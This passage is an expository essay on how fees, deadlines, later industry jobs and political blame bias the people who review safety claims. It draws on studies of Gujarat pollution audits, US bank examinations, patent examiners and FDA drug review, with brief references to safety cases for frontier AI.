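# Economic and Political Pressure on Reviewers to Accept Safety Claims

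## What a safety reviewer decides and how pressure reaches the decision

Before a nuclear reactor, an airliner, a medicine or an advanced AI system goes into use, someone other than its maker often examines the maker's claim that it is safe enough. The company or body making the claim is the applicant, and the person or body examining it is the reviewer. Reviewers can wrongly accept a claim or wrongly refuse one, and either decision can affect them personally. A refusal may lose them a client, cause a missed deadline, put off a future employer or lead to accusations that they are holding back the country's industry. An acceptance followed by an accident may end their career. Economic and political pressure works through these personal consequences. Some critics say it makes reviewers accept too much, while others say that reviewers sheltered from it become slow and overcautious.

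In many industries the applicant presents its claim as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The system counts as unsafe until the applicant shows otherwise. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on extending it to AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an imaginary AI model. The objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model lacks the capability to do such harm. The evidence is test results and reports from outside testers, and the scope is a release to anyone with a free online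 account. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Critics fear that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and to review.

### Verdicts and powers

A reviewer can accept, accept with conditions, ask for more evidence, or reject. Britain's assessment of new reactor designs formalizes most of these options. The Environment Agency, the environmental regulator, explains in *GDA Step 1 of the Rolls-Royce SMR* that it issues an interim statement of acceptability when issues remain open but the applicant has credible plans to resolve them. It issues neither an interim nor a full statement when the design is unsuitable or the plans are not credible. The safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gave Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor an interim confirmation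 in 2011 with 51 issues outstanding, and a full one only after almost three years of further regulatory work. ONR's interim confirmation for the UK EPR, a design by EDF and Areva, left 31 issues open.

Conditional acceptance is attractive to a reviewer under pressure because it avoids a refusal while putting the doubts on paper. How well it protects the public depends on what the applicant may do before those doubts are resolved. The regulator can still withhold final permission for a reactor that has not been built, but acting on the same issue in a system already in service means restricting or withdrawing something that people use and earn money from.

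Reviewers also differ in their powers. Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator acts on it. A licensing authority is both reviewer and decision-maker, and its refusal blocks the system. A consultant, or an outside evaluator without legal powers, can only advise the decision-maker or publish their findings, so their objections prevent harm only if someone who can stop the system acts on them.

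### Two errors and a threshold

A reviewer makes a false acceptance by accepting a safety claim that is untrue, and a false rejection by rejecting or delaying a system that is safe enough. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives an example of each from medicine. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004, and an epidemiologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to its use in place of similar drugs. As an example of false rejection, one estimate attributed more than 10,000 American deaths a year to the late arrival of the heart drug alprenolol, though Carpenter and Ting knew of no replication. Both numbers are rough, but the victims of a false rejection are especially hard to count because they are people who would have done better with something they never received.

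To choose between the errors, let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, *H* the cost of a false acceptance and *D* the cost of a false rejection. Accepting costs *pH* on average, and rejecting costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Accepting is the cheaper course when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*).

With *D* = 1 and *H* = 99, the threshold is 1%. At *p* = 0.5%, the expected loss is about 0.5 from accepting and about 1 from rejecting, so the reviewer should accept. At *p* = 2%, it is about 2 from accepting and about 1 from rejecting, so the reviewer should reject.

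Ordinary statistical practice implies a ratio similar to 99 to 1. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) cites a result by Tetenov that, under one standard theory of choice, a decision-maker who tests at the conventional 5% level gives wrongful approval 102 times the weight of wrongful refusal. The ratio should also vary from case to case. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) used US data on the burden of disease to weigh the two errors in drug trials. It found that trials should tolerate a false-positive rate of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapies, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, against the standard 2.5%. These are error rates of a test, not probabilities that a given drug is bad. By this reckoning, the standard is too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer, which bears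 on the long dispute over whether drug reviewers are too cautious.

The option to ask for more evidence adds a second threshold. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked this out for doctors, who may withhold treatment, treat, or test first. Suppose the delay from a further safety test counts as a loss of 0.1, and the test catches nine in ten unsafe systems and never fails a safe one. With the same *D* and *H*, the reviewer should accept at once if *p* is below about 0.11%, reject at once if it is above about 8.3%, and order the test if it is in between. That covers most of the range in which a reviewer would feel any doubt.

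### When the reviewer's costs are not the public's

So far *D* and *H* have been losses to everyone. A reviewer feels only some of them, and feels others that the public does not. Suppose blame for delay triples *D* to 3, while *H* falls by half to 49.5 because the applicant would share the blame for an accident, or because the accident would come after the reviewer had moved on. The threshold rises to 3/52.5, or about 5.7%, so this reviewer accepts a system with a one-in-twenty chance of being unsafe. If the loss from the test's delay triples too, the chance of the system being unsafe below which the test seems not worth ordering also rises, from 0.11% to about 0.67%.

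Suppose the reviewer fears blame only for accidents, so that *D* falls to 0.2 and *H* stays at 99. The threshold drops to about 0.2%, and the reviewer rejects systems that the public would be better off having. Two American think tanks that favour lighter regulation say this is the usual case in drug approval. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* cites the swine flu vaccine that the FDA approved in 1976, after which 532 people suffered paralysis and 32 of them died, and argues that such a mistaken approval can ruin an official's career. The Cato Institute (2016) adds that wrongful delay draws little attention, partly because manufacturers hesitate to antagonise the agency. Both arguments rest on incentives and anecdotes, and the incentive they describe is only half of the rule.

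In both examples, the reviewer may read the evidence honestly, arrive at the same *p* as a disinterested person, and still reach the wrong verdict, even though nobody has lied, taken a bribe or given an order.

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models how an interest group can produce this effect on purpose. The regulator in the model wants to serve the public but also wants peers or future employers to think her competent. A regulated firm, which knows its own costs, makes it known that it will publicise her error if she is wrongly tough and keep quiet if she is wrongly generous. Able regulators do not mind, since scrutiny shows their good judgement. Less able ones have a reason to make generous decisions, which no one will expose if they are wrong. But if they were always generous, any tough decision would mark a regulator as able, and less able regulators would gain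 by making one too, so they are sometimes tough and sometimes generous. Overall, regulators make generous decisions too often. The model concerns prices, and in safety review the applicant does not control all the publicity, because an accident exposes a generous mistake even if the applicant keeps quiet. Where accidents are rare or slow to appear, though, safety review is close to the model.

### Five channels

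Fees act on *D*. If the applicant pays the reviewer and can go elsewhere next time, a rejection costs the reviewer future income whether or not it was correct. If that loss is *F*, the threshold becomes (*D* + *F*)/(*D* + *H*), so *F* = 2 raises the original 1% to 3%. An adviser without the power to block is in a worse position, because they bear the loss even when their objection is ignored. If the decision-maker heeds only one objection in ten, the loss weighs ten times as much against the harm that objecting might prevent, and an adviser who cares equally about the public will stay silent until *p* passes 21%. A user fee, which an applicant pays a public agency towards the cost of reviewing its application, puts less pressure on the individual decision if the agency collects it whatever the verdict. The pressure comes instead through the agency's budget and through what the industry asks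 for in return.

A deadline also raises *D* once the date has passed and lateness counts as a failure. It affects *p* too, by leaving the reviewer with thinner evidence, and it can remove the option of asking for more. A reviewer who would have ordered another test must then guess, and may be wrong in either direction. Whether deadlines favour the applicant depends largely on the default. They do where silence counts as approval, but may not where an unfinished file counts as a refusal.

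The prospect of a later job in industry resembles a fee paid years after the review. The revolving door (the movement of staff between a reviewing body and the industry it reviews) gives reviewers a reason to avoid offending possible employers, which adds to *D*. It could also add to *H* if firms prefer to hire people known for rigour.

National competition is harder to classify, because those who invoke it present it as a loss to the public. If a rival country gains a lead with each month of delay, the true *D* is larger than it looks. The same people may add that the rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway, in which case refusing prevents less harm and *H* is smaller. Either claim could be correct. A reactor engineer or a toxicologist has no special competence to judge them, yet accepting either one moves the threshold, just as a finding about the system would. So even when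 no one is acting from self-interest, people can still disagree about whether the reviewer or an elected government should have the authority to set *D* and *H*.

Blame for delay raises *D* directly, through hostile hearings, press campaigns or the threat of a smaller budget. The channels also combine. Under delegation, the applicant's own employees make findings on the regulator's behalf, so an employee who objected would delay the company that pays their salary.

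### Kinds of insulation

Insulation is any rule or arrangement that lowers the personal or institutional cost of rejecting a safety claim. The main kinds answer five questions.

- Who pays? Public money, or a fee that the applicant must pay whatever the verdict and to a reviewer it did not choose, removes the loss *F*.
- Who appoints and dismisses? Fixed terms and dismissal only for cause protect a reviewer from an angry minister or client. A cooling-off period, during which a former reviewer may not work for those reviewed, postpones the reward from a later job.
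- Who sets the clock? A reviewer who can stop it when evidence is missing keeps the option of asking for more.
- Who may publish? Editorial control, the right to decide what a published assessment says, matters most to reviewers who cannot block, since publication is the only force their objection has.
- How does the organisation record dissent? A signed objection on file shields the objector after an accident and makes it costlier for a superior to overrule the objection.

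Insulating a reviewer from pressure can make them too cautious. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *D* to *H*, so shielding the reviewer equally from blame for delay and blame for accidents leaves it at 1%. Removing only the blame for delay lowers it towards the overcautious reviewer's 0.2%.

The same rule can also affect different kinds of pressure in opposite ways. Leaver tested her model of this on US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. Long terms of office should make bribery and other inducements worse, because a firm benefits for longer from a regulator it has won over. But they should reduce the fear of criticism, because a regulator with a secure post worries less about her reputation. Commissions with longer terms were more likely to open price reviews when the companies' costs were falling, which is when a review hurts the company. Each extra year of term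 was associated with a saving of about $20 a year for the average household. The effect did not appear in one family of her statistical models, and regulating electricity prices is very different from reviewing reactor safety. The result is still a reason for caution about the common remedy of short fixed terms and strict limits on later employment, since both can make a reviewer more anxious about the next job.

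### Regulatory capture and the reading of a record

Regulatory capture is a lasting bias in a regulator's decisions towards the interests of those it regulates. The idea comes mainly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, and that Samuel Huntington, Marver Bernstein and Gabriel Kolko had already described industry influence on regulators.

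Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition of capture, which requires that the industry intended to shift policy towards its interests and acted to do so. They ask anyone who alleges capture to give a testable account of the public interest, and to show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Decisions that favour large firms are not enough to meet that standard. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models how a regulator that is merely learning about products and responding to political pressure could produce the same pattern. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation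 without cancelling it. They expect weak capture to be common. On their definition, a reviewer who grows lenient because a legislature set a short deadline is under pressure but not captured, unless the industry worked to obtain the deadline.

A reviewer's record of refusals is weak evidence by itself, because applicants choose what to submit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) shows formally that applicants' choices affect a regulator's error rate, because it sees data only from those who opt in. In Carpenter and Ting's model, firms with the most promising early results apply first, while the others run more tests or give up. The regulator deters the worst products, so it never has to refuse them, but it cannot reliably screen out those just below its standard. In the British reactor assessment, *GDA Step 1 of the Holtec SMR* lists the applicant stopping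 or pausing partway among the possible outcomes.

Three invented reviewers show how little a refusal rate reveals. Each oversees an industry that develops 100 systems.

| | Unsafe systems | Withdrawn before a verdict | Decided | Refused | Refusal rate | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer, mixed applicants | 20 | 18 | 82 | 2 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Lenient reviewer, mixed applicants | 20 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 18 |
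| Strict reviewer, careful applicants | 2 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 0 |

The rates are almost identical, although one reviewer has let 18 unsafe systems through. Revision hides this difference as much as withdrawal does. If the strict reviewer's applicants had repaired their 18 designs instead of dropping them, that reviewer's rate would be exactly 2%.

Accidents would eventually reveal the differences between the three reviewers, but this could take years. If each of the 18 unsafe systems has a 1% chance of an accident each year, the lenient reviewer has about a 40% chance of seeing none in five years. Better evidence comes from files that preserve withdrawn applications, early drafts and overruled objections, and from comparing how reviewers with different incentives treat similar applicants.

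## Auditors, bank supervisors and patent examiners: measured effects of pay, later jobs and time

Reactor reviewers make few decisions, and no two reactors are quite alike, so it is hard to compare how reviewers with different incentives treat similar applicants. The comparison is easier where reviewers decide thousands of routine cases. Economists have made this comparison for pollution auditors in India, and for bank supervisors and patent examiners in the United States. In each setting they could also check the reviewers' decisions against other evidence, such as a second measurement, whether a bank later failed or how influential a patent became.

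### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler gases, and report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To guard against conflicts of interest, the rules required audit teams to have scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed the Board to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

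By 2009 hardly anyone believed the audit reports. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) interviewed auditors, plants and officials, who all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. Some said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, and the plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000. At those prices many auditors cannot have taken all the required samples. Officials expected false numbers and only skimmed the reports, so an auditor who filed a false one ran little risk.

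Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to change the arrangement at some plants in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules that had four parts, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
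- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff of independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

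A one-in-five check is a stronger deterrent than it may sound. If the checks are independent, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has an 89% chance of being backchecked at one or more of them.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the backcheckers found 59% over it. The backcheckers would have found the same cluster of readings just under the limit if plants had adjusted their equipment to meet it exactly. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because an auditor could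 save money by writing down a figure just inside the limit without measuring anything.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about four-fifths. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings at the treated plants still lay just under the limit, against 14% of the backchecks. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new rules. The improvement therefore cannot be explained by the new rules using more honest firms. Extra income alone cannot explain it either, because these firms had that income whichever plant they were visiting.

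The treated plants also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found their average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty for them. The Board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where the reading was over ten times the limit. The average fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300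 per plant and the costs at $1,300, and warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

About three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit, which is another weakness. Duflo and colleagues see signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old rules. The worst cases may therefore never have reached the reviewer, as with withdrawn applications in safety review.

### Why the parts of the Gujarat reform cannot be separated

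Duflo and colleagues applied the four changes as one package because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If plants can still choose their auditor, being known as lenient helps an auditor win business even when someone checks the reports. If nobody checks, a randomly assigned auditor can keep the higher fee without taking samples, or accept a bribe. And if the fee does not cover the cost of sampling, even an auditor with no reason to lie loses money by taking samples.

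Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, and reported pollution at the treated plants then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The result held under several ways of modelling the underlying trend, but the researchers had not randomised the date, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

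The package changed two terms of the threshold rule at once. It removed *F*, the future income that a reviewer loses by rejecting, and raised the auditor's personal share of *H*, the loss from a false acceptance. The experiment therefore supports combining a central fund with assignment by lot and repeat measurements more strongly than it supports changing only the source of the money, as in proposals for pooled funding of AI assessors.

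Duflo and colleagues knew of no other audit market in which the audited party does not hire the auditor. 3ie, which helped fund the study, says in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the researchers later promoted their findings within Indian government agencies and with the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### Bank supervisors who take turns

A public agency can also depend financially on the firms it reviews. American banks choose their supervisor when they choose between a national and a state charter. Blair and Kushmeider (2006), in *Challenges to the Dual Banking System*, explain that national banks pay fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, while state-chartered banks pay their state. State-chartered banks are also supervised by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) or the Federal Reserve, which do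 not charge them for it. A bank that changes its charter takes its fee to a different agency, so the Comptroller and the states can both lose income by being strict. Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, examine this link between a bank regulator's funding and its incentives.

Comparing banks under different supervisors proves little by itself, because a bank with something to hide can choose the supervisor that suits it. The Riegle Act of 1994 incidentally removed this difficulty. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in one year, so state and federal examiners began alternating at the same state-chartered bank every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied these rotations from 1996 to 2010. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 that covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity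 and sensitivity to market risk. The calendar, not the bank's condition, determined which examiners came, so a steady difference between their ratings had to come from the examiners.

Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often when their turn came. The gap was widest for management, the part of the rating that depends most on judgement. Banks also seem to have put their accounts in better order before a federal visit, so the true gap was probably larger than measured. During the federal turns, banks reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits. The rotation covered only banks whose last rating was 1 or 2, so many of the downgrades were early warnings to fairly healthy banks.

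Agarwal and colleagues do not think federal examiners were too harsh, which would have made their extra downgrades false rejections. States whose examiners were most lenient relative to the federal ones had higher rates of bank failure, and their failed banks cost more to wind up. A wide gap between a bank's state and federal ratings also predicted its later failure. These are correlations, and a local slump could both make examiners more lenient and cause banks to fail. Still, the evidence fits delay in correcting real problems better than it fits federal overcaution. Alternating between state and federal examiners was also more lenient than the older system, in which both assessed the bank in every period.

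Agarwal and colleagues attributed the state examiners' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, and also to a shortage of staff and money. The gap grew when economic conditions worsened, and local unemployment explained more of it than any other factor they examined. They found no support for corruption, in which they included the hope of a later job in banking.

In the threshold rule, concern for local jobs belongs to *D*, the loss from a false rejection, rather than to the examiner's private benefit, and a state official may have good reason to give it weight. But *H* falls largely on other people, because the insurance fund that repays depositors is national. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Washington Mutual's failure alone would have emptied the fund in 2008 if JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the bank's assets. When a state examiner spares a weak bank, most of the benefit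 stays within the state, while much of the risk passes to the rest of the country.

Fees may also explain some of the gap, since the banks in the rotation paid fees to the state agencies but not to the federal ones. The rotation cannot isolate the effect of fees, because state and federal examiners also differ in budgets, staff and ties to the local economy.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

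Agarwal and colleagues compared state agencies with federal ones, and states with one another. That method can miss favours that individual officials do for individual firms. Records at the US Patent and Trademark Office allow a finer comparison, because they link each decision to the person who made it.

A false acceptance here is an undeserved patent, which lets its owner stop others from using an invention. Each application goes largely by chance to one examiner within a specialised group, who decides whether to grant the patent and how much it will cover. A supervisor must sign off, but this is usually a formality. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney in private practice can start at up to $160,000. The law firms that offer these jobs also file most applications for inventors, so examiners regularly rule on the work of firms they might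 like to join.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked over a million patent applications decided between 2001 and 2015 to the examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The low end of each range comes from the most demanding comparison, which adjusts for each examiner's general generosity and each firm's success with other examiners.

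Such a pattern could arise innocently. An examiner who happens to receive good applications from one firm might grant more of them, come to admire the firm and apply for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for signs that examiners hoped for a job before they became lenient.

Examiners who later joined a firm had grant rates 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district, which they might have joined instead. Grant rates for the future employer itself were higher by an average of 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak years, when firms hired few examiners and leniency was less likely to lead to a job.

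A third test used where the examiners had gone to college, because those who left tended to take jobs nearby, a preference formed before they reviewed any applications. Examiners who later left for private practice granted more patents to firms near their old college, while those who stayed at the office did not. If loyalty to a familiar town were the cause, both groups should have favored those firms.

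Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, a common if imperfect measure of an invention's importance. They were also broader. Examination usually adds about 65 words of qualification to a patent's shortest independent claim, which narrows what the owner can stop others from doing, but it added about 12 to 14 fewer words when the firm later hired the examiner.

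The four findings agree, and together they are good evidence that the prospect of a job affects decisions. They are not evidence of explicit bargains because, as Tabakovic and Wollmann point out, unspoken understandings would produce the same results. So would a wish not to annoy someone whom one may soon ask for a favour.

### Too little time to refuse

Time pressure also affects patent examiners, even those who don't want to leave. An examiner who refuses an application must give reasons and then read any revised claims the applicant submits in response, whereas a grant closes the file. Examiners can earn bonuses for output, though these seldom exceed 10% of base pay, and their supervisors have an interest in the whole group's output. Tabakovic and Wollmann add that an examiner can submit a large batch of decisions at the end of a reporting period, leaving the supervisor no time to check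 them.

When the patent office promotes examiners, it gives them less time for each application, so researchers can compare the same examiner's decisions before and after the change. Frakes and Wasserman, whom Tabakovic and Wollmann cite, used records of individual applications in this way to study whether short time allowances lead examiners to grant invalid patents. The concern is reasonable because a reviewer short of time will tend to accept when a refusal takes longer to justify than an acceptance.

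The bank and audit studies measured the effects of a related shortage. State bank supervisors with less money and fewer staff were more lenient, and auditors in Gujarat whose fees did not cover sampling reported compliance by default. Neither group responded to scarce resources by refusing more often. However, reviewers in both settings could pass an applicant without doing much work, whereas drug reviewers facing a deadline can still send the application back.

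### Do later jobs reward toughness?

The revolving door may instead make officials stricter, if private employers want skill and officials can show it by winning hard cases. DeHaan and co-authors (2015) found support for this at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary of the result, law firms that defended companies against the SEC tended to hire its harsher prosecutors. In banking, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found no sign of capture when they compared different states and periods.

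These findings can be reconciled with the patent evidence. The SEC result concerns how harsh a lawyer was overall, not how that lawyer treated a particular defendant, and an official can do rigorous work in general and still go easy on one firm. Patent examiners who later left did roughly that. The patents they granted drew 6% to 9% more citations on average than those of their colleagues, but the ones they granted to future employers drew fewer. The departing examiners also granted about 7% more patents overall, so the data show better judgement in general rather than greater severity.

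Evidence on credit-rating analysts is similarly mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite Kempf's finding that analysts were more accurate overall but gave somewhat higher ratings to their future employers. They describe the effect in a related study by Cornaggia and co-authors as modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The revolving door can therefore look harmless, or even beneficial, when results are averaged over an agency's whole staff, even if particular decisions are biased.

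Former officials can also influence their old regulator. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, report that nearly one in three US banks has a board member who used to work for a bank regulator or has advised one. These banks shifted more of their risk to the public safety net than other banks did. Lim and colleagues argue that the connections biased the regulators, and they reject two other explanations, an exchange of favours and inside knowledge of how to avoid supervision. Retired officials who joined Japanese power companies raise the same concern in nuclear safety. A cooling-off period probably does less to limit this influence than to limit job-seeking, because former colleagues still know one another when it ends.

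The effect also seems to differ between agencies. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, contrasts the evidence of capture at the patent office with a worry that the SEC's division heads share a culture with the industry, rather than that they do favours for one firm.

Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend banning later employment. A ban could discourage able people from joining the agency, and the hope of a good job may make examiners work harder. Because the bias favours particular firms, taking examiners off those firms' applications would seem more precise. But examiners were also lenient towards nearby firms that never hired them, and a rule that applied only once an examiner had begun talks with an employer would miss those cases.

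### From routine reviews to safety cases

The Gujarat reform depended on a quick and fairly cheap way to find out the truth. An engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later, take the same reading and compare the results. Nobody can do that with a claim that a reactor or an AI model is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A second team can rerun the reviewer's tests or redo the calculations. That would catch invented or skipped work, which was the main failing in Gujarat, but not a mistaken assumption that both teams share. Paying for accuracy is difficult for the same reason, because the employer would have to pay reviewers long before anyone knew who had been right.

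The bias could be larger in safety review than in patents because late errors also reduce the reviewer's share of *H*. But a wrongly accepted safety claim is more likely to kill people than an undeserved patent is, and the thought of deaths may restrain a safety reviewer more than any penalty would restrain a patent examiner. None of the studies measures the net effect of these two differences.

Safety decisions also involve more people than patent decisions. One patent examiner can do a favour almost unnoticed, but many specialists review a reactor or a new drug, so one person's career plans should matter less unless that person leads the review or is the only expert on a critical point. The bank study shows that this protection is limited. Teams of examiners assigned those ratings, and the gap between state and federal ratings still appeared. Local unemployment and a tight budget affected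 the whole agency, so colleagues had no reason to correct one another.

Random assignment is harder to transfer to reviews of reactor designs or advanced AI systems, because few organisations can assess them and each needs months to learn the details. Gujarat, by contrast, had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and a visit took about a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must spend heavily on getting to know a client. But in an industry with only a handful of companies, a reviewer who stays with one applicant for years is working with one of the few likely future employers.

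The small number of safety decisions also limits what anyone can measure. Tabakovic and Wollmann used a million patent applications to detect a difference of about ten percentage points, and no reactor regulator makes nearly that many decisions. Evidence about pressure on safety reviewers therefore has to come mostly from the files of single cases and from inquiries after accidents.

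## Drug review in the United States: deadlines, user fees and blame for delay

The FDA has approved enough new drugs for researchers to count what happened to them afterwards. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) assembled records of 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. Its reviewers had no deadline for most of that period, but since 1992 they have had deadlines and the agency has depended partly on applicants' fees. Probably no other safety reviewers have left so large a record of decisions under both pressures. That record is a useful guide to newer deadlines, such as the 18-month limit on American reactor reviews, though a mistaken drug approval usually comes to light sooner than a mistaken reactor approval would.

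### The bargain of 1992

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it refused. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use the money to hire more reviewers and decide on applications by set dates. The target for a standard drug was 12 months from submission, cut to 10 months after 1997. The target was six months for a priority drug, meaning one with no satisfactory alternative or a significant advantage over existing treatments. The FDA agreed to meet the target for 90% of applications.

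The FDA can meet its review-time target by either approving or refusing a drug, so the target is more neutral between approval and refusal than the time limits on patent examiners are.

The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fiscal year 2026 fee of $4,682,003 for a drug application with clinical data, up from $4,310,002 the year before. An application without clinical data costs half as much. Companies also pay a program fee, $442,213 in 2026, for drugs already on the market. An applicant owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot apply to another American agency instead, so a single refusal costs the FDA no income.

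The pressure comes from the need to renew the Act, which lapses every five years unless Congress extends it. Congress has done so six times, most recently in 2022. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry representatives settle the performance goals in an agreement that accompanies the legislation (Congressional Research Service, 2008), so applicants help set how fast the agency reviews their drugs. No law compels the FDA to meet the goals, but Carpenter and colleagues argue that missing them would have put tens of millions of dollars for staff at risk, embarrassed the agency and caused trouble with Congress.

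That risk has grown with the agency's dependence on fees. In 2008 companies paid about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* puts their share of the human drugs programme at 65% in fiscal year 2016, when fees supported 3,351 full-time posts. The Alliance for Patient Access (2025), an advocacy group, gives about 75% for 2023. The three figures may not cover the same activities, but that would not explain such a large increase.

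The FDA's financial report for 2024 lists conditions that Congress requires the agency to meet before it can collect and spend the fees. Public funding for the agency must at least match the 1997 level after an adjustment, and the FDA must spend at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997. These rules prevent Congress from replacing that public funding with fees, but they allow fees to pay for nearly all the growth, which is roughly what happened.

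### Approvals bunch before the deadline

Researchers can fairly easily establish whether deadlines affect reviewers at all. Carpenter and colleagues estimated, for each month of a review, the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. They examined only drugs that eventually won approval, and adjusted for the size of the agency's staff and differences between the 50 largest companies.

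For priority drugs under the six-month target, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the Act, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. For standard drugs, the chance of approval showed a peak in the twelfth month while the target was 12 months, and in the tenth month once the target became 10 months.

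The change in 1997 is especially persuasive because a general improvement in the FDA's efficiency would have shortened reviews without producing a peak that moved with the target. The fall after the deadline also fits a reviewer who responds to incentives. Once an application is late, it counts as late whether the FDA decides next week or in six months, so staff have a reason to turn to files they can still finish on time.

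### Disputed evidence on safety

Bunching approvals just before a deadline would do no harm if reviewers had only stopped wasting time. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested this in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* by comparing drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They looked at whether each drug later left the market for safety reasons, whether it acquired a boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label), and whether the manufacturer discontinued one of its dosage forms, such as a particular strength of tablet.

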